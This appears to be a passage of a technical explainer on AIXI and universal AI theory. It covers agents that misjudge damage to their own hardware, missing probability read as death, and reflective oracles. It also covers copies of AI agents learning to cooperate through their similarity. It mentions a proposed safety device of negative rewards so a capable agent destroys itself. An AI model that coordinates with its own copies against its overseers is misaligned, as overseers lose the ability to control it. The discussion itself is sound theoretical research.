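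Wyeth proved that the recalculating version handles such interference as well as AIXI would if its environment sometimes altered its commands. After a few harmless disturbances, a short program that links damage to altered commands would predict that an anvil would alter them permanently. The agent could then avoid the first anvil it came across, without a near-accident to learn from.

This is the best reply to the anvil example, because it addresses a danger that gives no warning. But the argument from harmless disturbances to anvils is informal, and engineers have to carry out the disturbances first. Wyeth also could not show that an approximation of this agent would learn to value faster hardware. His series *AIXI Agent foundations* argues that researchers should state AIXI's supposed limitations rigorously within the theory, and he expects many can be repaired or don't arise in practice.

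### Would AIXI doubt that its actions matter?

Paul Christiano predicted a different failure in an earlier post, *AIXI and Existential Despair*. He imagined an approximation of AIXI running on a computer in an indestructible box, with one wire for its inputs and another for its outputs. The laws and initial state of the universe have a short description, and locating the signals on the two wires takes another 10,000 bits.

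Two models fit everything the agent sees. In the first, the agent's output determines the signal on the output wire, and physics determines everything else. In the second, physics determines everything, including what the computer in the box does, and the agent's output has no separate effect. Christiano estimated that the second model is around 10,000 bits shorter because it doesn't have to specify where the output enters the world. That would give it about 10³⁰¹⁰ times the weight of the first.

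Under the second model, every action leads to the same reward, so it can't affect the agent's choice. Christiano argued that the first model wouldn't determine the choice either, because many strange models are longer than the second but far shorter than the first. In one of them, the agent's outputs do nothing unless the agent sends a particular string of 19 bits, which brings a huge reward. The agent tries the string, gets nothing and moves on to a similar model with another string. Christiano considered this erratic behavior worse than the anvil problem, which arises only if the agent believes its outputs matter.

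Some readers replied that the strange models would cancel out, since for every string that one model predicts will bring a reward, another predicts a punishment. But if the strange models take about 60 extra bits, they outweigh the first model by a factor of roughly 10³⁰⁰⁰, so even a tiny imbalance between the predicted rewards and punishments would decide what the agent does.

A more serious problem is that the second model has to predict what the computer in the box will do, while the first model takes the agent's actions as given. No program can make this prediction for AIXI itself, because AIXI is incomputable. Suppose the percepts reveal each action, and the best available physical model gives the actual action a probability of 0.9. That model then loses about 0.15 bits per action relative to the first model, so a lead of 10,000 bits disappears after about 66,000 actions.

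Christiano had anticipated that approximations of AIXI, which can't simulate themselves either, might avoid the problem in a similar way. He thought this was unreliable, because an agent that could observe its own circuits might work out that they already determine its output. His argument therefore applies better to a machine that can predict its own hardware well than to AIXI.

### Missing probability as death

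AIXI does have something like a concept of death. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the probability missing from the universal prior, which comes from programs that stop printing, as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. In the earlier example, where 2/7 was missing, the agent would estimate a 2/7 chance of dying.

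Their reason is that an agent is a rule that turns histories into actions, and each new action requires a new percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI gives this outcome the same value as entering a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0. Bensinger was therefore wrong to say that death is missing from AIXI's hypotheses, though his point about the extra bits still applies.

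The value of death stays at 0 even if the designers shift the reward scale. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can either live for ten more cycles, earning 0.5 in each, or die at once. The designers then subtract 1 from every reward, so rewards run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1.

| | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Live for ten cycles | 5 | −5 |
| Die at once | 0 | 0 |
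| Choice | Live | Die |

Subtracting the same number from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, but here it turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. Martin and colleagues proved both results for AIμ, which knows the true probabilities, for the case where an action leads to certain and immediate death.

They suggested using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledged that a suicidal agent is dangerous too, so designers would have to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself. The device depends on how the agent represents death. If its model uses ordinary probabilities that add up to 1, its designers have to include death explicitly and choose a reward for it.

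When AIXI doesn't know its environment, surviving makes it more confident that it is safe. Suppose it gives equal probability to two hypotheses that differ only in that one includes a 10% chance of death in each cycle. Every cycle it survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9. After 44 cycles, that hypothesis has a probability of about 1%, and AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying in the next cycle is about 0.1%. If the risky hypothesis is true, the real chance is still 10%. Only its own death would be evidence of the risk, and AIXI can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate eventually falls to 0 along the history it experiences, even if the environment is risky.

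AIXI can still avoid actions it has never tried because it predicts that they would kill it. In an example by Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence that jumping is safe and can keep predicting that it would die. Whether it predicted this at the start depends on the weights of its programs.

The same is true of the anvil. If AIXI assigns a probability of 1/1,024 to the hypothesis that the blow will kill it, and otherwise expects a reward of 0.5 per cycle for 1,000 cycles, the risk lowers its expected reward by only about 0.49. It would drop the anvil for any larger gain in reward.

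### Death or ignorance?

In their paper on utility functions, Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops printing might simply fail to predict what comes next. The missing probability would then represent ignorance and could be assigned to any future.

They describe an environment in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 has a 50% chance of giving a reward of 2 and a 50% chance of ending the percepts. Discounting multiplies successive rewards by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. The value of always taking action 2 depends on how we interpret the end of the percepts.

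| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always taking action 2 |
|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst possible future | 4/3 |
| Ignored, with the remaining probabilities scaled up to 1 | 2 |

An agent that treats the gap as death chooses action 1, and the other two choose action 2. The value under ignorance is higher than under death because the only possible rewards here are 1 and 2, so even the worst future gives a reward of 1 per cycle. If 0 were also a possible reward, assuming the worst would give the same value as death. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. The mathematics therefore allows AIXI to treat the missing probability as death and try to avoid it, but doesn't show that this interpretation is right.

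### Treating actions as part of the world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examined the most direct way to weaken the boundary between agent and environment. Their "joint AIXI" uses Solomonoff's prior to predict a single sequence of actions and percepts, so its programs have to account for what the agent does as well as what it sees. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail, but nobody had analyzed it in detail.

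The agent therefore treats its own choice as evidence about the world. Suppose two programs are equally likely. Under one, the agent takes action A 90% of the time and every action gives a reward of 1. Under the other, it takes A 10% of the time and every action gives a reward of 0. The action doesn't affect the reward, and AIXI values both actions at 0.5. Joint AIXI gives the first program more weight when it considers A, so it values A at 0.9 and the alternative at 0.1. It chooses A because A is evidence of a higher reward, even though A doesn't cause it.

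Wyeth and Hutter proved that joint AIXI's predictions can fail in a very simple environment, where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. For some incomputable sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably certain of this rule. AIXI's own prior does not have this problem. They also found that if joint AIXI redistributes the missing probability so that the total is always 1, it learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. It is not yet known whether this also works for environments that involve chance.

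The negative result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose those actions itself. The paper doesn't prove whether joint AIXI would drop the anvil. Wyeth and Hutter say the technical difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to leave actions out of what the prior has to explain. They prefer a version called reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses can include agents as powerful as itself. Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so they don't know how it would treat self-improvement.

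### Removing the boundary

Bensinger wanted to replace AIXI's hypotheses with descriptions of whole physical worlds, together with "bridge hypotheses" that link the agent's percepts and computations to events in those worlds. In AIXI this link is fixed, because each hypothesis is a program and the percepts are whatever it prints. An agent that considered several possible links could learn that its thoughts depend on a particular chip, and therefore that breaking the chip would change them. He admitted that the proposal was informal. Nobody had shown that a prior favoring simple worlds and simple links would lead to better decisions.

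In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further with a model called space-time embedded intelligence, which puts the agent, to varying degrees, inside the computation that produces the universe. Wyeth and Hutter describe the most extreme version, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. The environment can copy, alter or erase those bits like any others, so the model needs no special rules for damage, upgrades or death.

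This version loses most of what makes AIXI informative. Nothing guarantees that the bits will keep receiving percepts, choosing actions or maximizing anything, so the maximizations over future actions in Hutter's equation no longer apply. A designer can still ask which initial bits would lead to the best future, but the answer depends on everything the universe might do to them. Wyeth and Hutter think the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes too little.

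## Can AIXI reason about agents like itself?

In the February 2003 debate on the AGI list, Yudkowsky gave a game in which the player has to cooperate with an exact copy of itself as an example of a problem that people can solve but AIXItl can't. He had promised a fair challenge that someone could physically set up, with success measured only by reward, so that nobody could blame the result on AIXItl's goals.

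### The game against a copy

The game resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky's later essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* uses payoffs that make the conflict easy to see. The table shows what the player earns.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 2 |

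Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating, whatever the copy does. But a person who faces an exact copy with the same information can reason that both will make the same decision. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation, worth 3, and mutual defection, worth 2, so the person cooperates.

AIXItl can't predict its copy by simulating it. Each of AIXItl's programs runs for at most t steps, while the copy runs about 2ˡ such programs in every cycle. Even if l were only 10, the copy would do about 1,000 times as much work as any program used to predict it. AIXI's programs have no such limits, but AIXI can't predict its copy either, because the copy is incomputable and no program of any length can calculate what it will do. Yudkowsky wrote that AIXI's decision process can't handle "Golden correlations", a term he did not define on the list and had explained to only two other people.

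However, an agent doesn't need to simulate its copy to cooperate with it. When the game repeats, a very short program can take the agent's move and print the same move for the other player. This program is wrong about the cause, since the agent's move doesn't produce the copy's, but its predictions are always right because the two agents are identical and see the same things. The program is therefore never ruled out, and Solomonoff's limit applies to AIXI's predictions in this game after all.

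Whether AIXI then cooperates depends on exploration, as in the earlier two-action example. Suppose it assigns probability 0.2 to this "mirror" program and 0.8 to a program in which the other player always defects. Over m rounds, always defecting earns 2m. Cooperating first earns 3m if the mirror program is correct, and 2(m − 1) if it is wrong and the agent goes back to defecting. The average is 2.2m − 1.6, which exceeds 2m when m is greater than 8. The copy makes the same calculation and cooperates in the same round, and this rules out the program that always defects. AIXI may later defect to find out whether the copy cooperates regardless, but the copy will defect in that round too, which again raises the probability of the mirror program.

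So the argument against either agent is weaker than it looks when the game repeats and the players' situations are identical. It is stronger for a single game, where a person who has only read the rules can cooperate at once. It is also stronger when the copies see different things. If one copy has to take the left door and the other the right, the mirror program fails, and the agent has to know what it would have done in the other's place. There may be no program that calculates this for AIXI.

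Readers on LessWrong later discussed the same issue. One suggested letting two identical agents use mirrors to learn what they look like, with a smiley face that lights up whenever they get a reward, and then putting them in a room together. Another replied that AIXItl's hypotheses can't include a full model of AIXItl itself. That is correct, but the mirror program shows that a full model isn't always necessary.

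### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

A world that contains a second AIXI is in general not among AIXI's hypotheses. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate or at least approach from below, and AIXI's own behavior is harder to calculate than that. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI isn't even limit computable, which means that no program can find its actions by guessing and then revising each guess a finite number of times, even if nobody has to know which revision is the last. They also constructed a limit-computable agent whose expected reward is arbitrarily close to AIXI's.

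Game theorists say a player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", a phrase from Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993), if they give some positive probability to what is really going on, including how the other players behave. Solomonoff's limit on the total error holds only if the beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give the true source some weight.

AIXI may still predict well without the guarantee. One of the anonymous AIXI specialists who responded to Bensinger's essays accepted that AIXI can't model another AIXI perfectly, but expected its approximations to become increasingly accurate. That seems likely if the other agent's behavior is regular, as in the game against a copy, but no theorem supports it in general.

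In some games, the players cannot both predict each other perfectly. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. If both could predict each other with certainty, both would choose the winning reply, which is impossible because only one can win. A theory in which agents model one another correctly must therefore allow random choices.

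A small set of hypotheses can avoid the problem. Suppose each player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma considers only opponents who cooperate until round n (possibly infinite) or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The best reply to any mixture of these opponents is to cooperate for a while and then defect forever, or never to defect first. These replies are also in the set, so two such players have a grain of truth about each other. But the set excludes nearly all other strategies, such as those that forgive a single defection.

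The obvious way to repair AIXI, adding more hypotheses, recreates the problem for a more powerful agent. Suppose every program could consult a device that calculates AIXI's actions. The hypotheses would then include a world with a second AIXI. But a new agent that averages over all these programs has to deal with the ones that never stop, and the device can't identify them, because Turing's argument applies to programs that use the device just as it does to ordinary ones. The new agent is therefore more powerful than its hypotheses, and two such agents can't model each other. A stronger device would have the same limitation with the programs that use it.

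### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way to stop this regress. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer could answer. Theirs answers questions about programs that may flip coins and may also consult the same oracle. Each question names a program and a number p, and asks whether the program prints 1 with a probability greater than p. The answers have to follow three rules:

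- If the probability of printing 1 is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability of printing 0 is greater than 1 − p, it answers no.
- In all other cases it may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any probability.

If the program is certain to stop and print 0 or 1, the third rule applies only when the probability of 1 is exactly p, but the freedom it allows is enough to remove contradictions.

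Suppose a program is designed to do the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts. It queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always answers yes is wrong because the program then always prints 0, and one that always answers no is wrong because the program then always prints 1.

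Now let the oracle answer yes with probability q, so that the program prints 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is less than 1/2, the program prints 1 more than half the time, so the first rule requires the oracle always to answer yes, which is a contradiction. If q is greater than 1/2, the second rule requires it always to answer no, which is also a contradiction. If q is exactly 1/2, the program prints 1 exactly half the time, so the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random, and its answers are consistent with the program's behavior. If the program's query had used 0.8 instead of 1/2, the only consistent oracle would have answered yes 20% of the time, and the program would have printed 1 with probability 0.8.

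The same oracle has to give consistent answers about every program at once. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. John Nash used the same kind of theorem to prove that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

The oracle is closely connected to game theory. Suppose both players in matching pennies ask the oracle whether the other is more likely to show heads or tails, then choose the winning response. If the player who wants to match were more likely to show heads, the opponent would always show tails. But then the first player would also always show tails, which contradicts the assumption. Every other imbalance leads to a similar contradiction. The oracle's answers are consistent only if both players choose heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

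If a program runs forever, it prints neither 1 nor 0, so neither of the first two rules applies and the oracle may give any answer. The oracle's answers therefore can't be used to tell which programs stop. This limitation is useful because without it, the agents that use the oracle would need a stronger one.

### What happens when such agents play each other?

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used the oracle to build a version of AIXI that is included in its own set of hypotheses. The set contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can simulate. Such a program can also simulate a weighted average of these environments, because the oracle supplies an answer even where a program would never stop.

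The agent also has to find its best action. To compare actions A and B, it can use a program that prints 1 with probability (1 + V(A) − V(B))/2, where V is an action's expected value on a scale from 0 to 1. If A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.4, the program prints 1 with probability 0.65. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, is told yes, and takes A. If the two actions have equal value, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may choose at random. This random choice between equally good actions is essential, as Kim and Lee point out about their own agent, AIQI.

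The agent with the highest expected reward is therefore a program with access to the oracle, and so is any computable game that includes several such agents. Each player's hypotheses include the other players, even though they are just as powerful and have hypotheses about that player. Each player's predictions along the history it experiences then converge to the true probabilities, as Solomonoff's predictions do for computable sources.

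This solves the problem of prediction, but the agent can still choose badly. It can have a dogmatic prior of the kind that Leike and Hutter constructed, and never try the actions that would correct its beliefs. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein therefore turned to Thompson sampling. An agent that uses it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. It occasionally picks even a hypothesis with a probability of 1%, so it keeps exploring.

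They proved that such agents learn to play each other well in any computable game, even if they aren't told the rules or that other players exist. For any small positive number ε, the probability that the players are in an ε-Nash equilibrium approaches 1. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the work. It shows that players who know the rules of a repeated game and need to learn only how the others behave reach an ε-Nash equilibrium by ordinary Bayesian reasoning, while players who don't know the rules reach one by Thompson sampling. In both cases the strategies can be limit computable, which means that a program that keeps revising its answer could in principle converge on them, as no program can for the original AIXI.

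The theorem applies only when all the agents consult the same oracle, and an equilibrium may be bad for everyone. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its reward from 3 to 5 by defecting. The 2016 agents can model their copies, but a Nash equilibrium assumes that one player can change its choice while the other's stays the same, which is false for exact copies.

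### Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

One way around this is to let the players read each other's source code before they move. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that do this. The simplest cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs will each find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. They cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

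This is a better answer to the problem than requiring an exact copy, because it works between different programs that follow the same principle. But the players must show each other their code and know that the code they read is the code that will run. AIXI gets only observations and rewards, and would have to infer from them what kind of agent it faces.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

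In November 2025, Alexander Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed an agent that makes this inference. Their paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, calls each of the agent's hypotheses a "universe". As in joint AIXI from the previous section, each hypothesis covers the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and the agent uses its predictions of both to plan.

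As a result, the agent can learn about others by learning about itself. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons why agents might resemble each other. They may have a common origin, like several AI systems built from the same underlying model, or they may have arrived independently at the same solution to a problem. The possibility of a common origin makes the game against a copy much less artificial than it was in 2003, when one could still dismiss it as a puzzle designed to make AIXI fail.

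Suppose the agent believes that the other player's move will match its own with probability s, whichever move it makes. If it cooperates, its expected reward is 3s. If it defects, its expected reward is 2s + 5(1 − s), or 5 − 3s. Cooperating is better when s exceeds 5/6. At s = 0.9, the expected reward is 2.7 for cooperating and 2.3 for defecting. If the other player is an exact copy, s is 1 and the expected rewards are 3 and 2.

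This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects. It holds the probability that the other player cooperates fixed, whatever the agent does, so defecting is always worth 2 more than cooperating. Classical game theory takes the causal view. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential view is the rational one for an agent that belongs to the world it predicts, because the similarity between agents is a real feature of that world.

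The evidential view can also lead to bad choices. In the earlier example, Joint AIXI would have given up almost 0.8 of reward to take an action that was evidence of being in a better world, even though the action could not affect which world it was in. Experience soon corrects this mistake, since the agent can tell from the first reward which world it is in. But the example shows that an action and a reward may be correlated for reasons unrelated to another agent making the same decision, and the agent has to learn to tell these cases apart.

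### How similar does a simple universe make its agents?

The agent starts from a universal prior over universes, which gives simpler universes more weight. Suppose the shortest description of a certain agent takes 1,000 bits. Describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000 bits, but describing two copies of the same agent takes 1,000 bits plus perhaps 10 more to specify that the program appears twice. The universe with two copies therefore gets about 2⁹⁹⁰ times as much weight as the one with unrelated agents. In general, the prior favors universes whose agents have something in common.

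Meulemans and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under such a prior, the agent's policy and its environment always have positive mutual information, so knowing one helps to predict the other. They conclude that reasoning from similarity follows from Occam's razor and isn't an extra assumption. The theorem doesn't establish that the connection is strong enough to change the agent's choice. If s were 0.6 in the game above, defecting would still be better, worth 3.2 against 1.8 for cooperating. Anyone who doubts that simple universes are more probable, as Dominitz and Manski do, has no reason to accept the conclusion.

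The agent's predictions converge to the truth only if its own universe is among its hypotheses. That universe contains the agent, whose actions depend on all its hypotheses, so the grain of truth problem returns. Meulemans and colleagues solve it with a reflective oracle. Their hypotheses include every computable universe and universes with agents like their own. The endless chain of agents' beliefs about each other's beliefs can also be consistent. This approach avoids the failure that Wyeth and Hutter found in joint AIXI. That failure required an adversary to pick the actions, but here a program with access to the oracle produces them, and the agent considers all such programs.

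### What kind of equilibrium do the agents reach?

Meulemans and colleagues define two replacements for the Nash equilibrium. In an "embedded equilibrium", each agent does the best it can given how similar the agents really are, so exact copies cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a "subjective embedded equilibrium", each agent does the best it can given its beliefs about the universe, itself and its resemblance to the others. Their main theorem about behavior is that agents with a grain of truth converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, to within any small ε.

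That guarantee still allows an agent to be wrong about what would follow from actions it doesn't take. Suppose two copies have defected for a long time, and each is 99% sure that both will defect again. Each gives a 0.8% chance that only its own move will change, perhaps through some fault, and a 0.2% chance that both moves will change together. Each therefore puts the probability that the other cooperates, given that it cooperates itself, at 0.2/(0.8 + 0.2), or 20%. Cooperating is then worth 0.6 and defecting is worth 2, so both go on defecting.

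Nothing in their experience contradicts these beliefs. Each predicts the other almost perfectly and acts optimally given its beliefs, so they are in a subjective embedded equilibrium. If the two small probabilities were swapped, cooperating would be worth 2.4 and they would switch to it. The theorem therefore allows copies to cooperate but doesn't guarantee that they will. This still improves on the Nash equilibrium, which rules out cooperation in the single game.

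### What does the new agent still leave out?

Predicting its own actions could help an agent with some of the problems of having a body. A universe can describe how both the agent and its surroundings change. In the earlier example, AIXI used the hammer. An agent would leave it alone if it had learned how damage affects its choices and relied on its predictions of those choices when planning.

But the agent's history is still a sequence of actions and percepts, with one action in every cycle. The formalism doesn't specify which physical object in the universe carries out the agent's calculations. An agent that is only a pattern of bits in a larger machine might stop having actions and percepts, as in Orseau and Ring's most extreme model.

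The agent also has unlimited computing power and uses an oracle that nobody can build. Real agents must use only part of their memory and time to model others as large as themselves, a difficulty Yudkowsky raised about AIXItl. A reflective oracle removes this difficulty by assumption, so it can't show how a limited agent should deal with it. Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in AI agents built on language models, which can predict both actions and their results because they learn from records of both. Developers usually treat that ability only as a starting point, then train the model to repeat whatever earned reward in the past. Using the predictions to plan would be closer to the theory, but a model with limited memory may lack a grain of truth about its copies, and the convergence theorem applies only to agents that have one.
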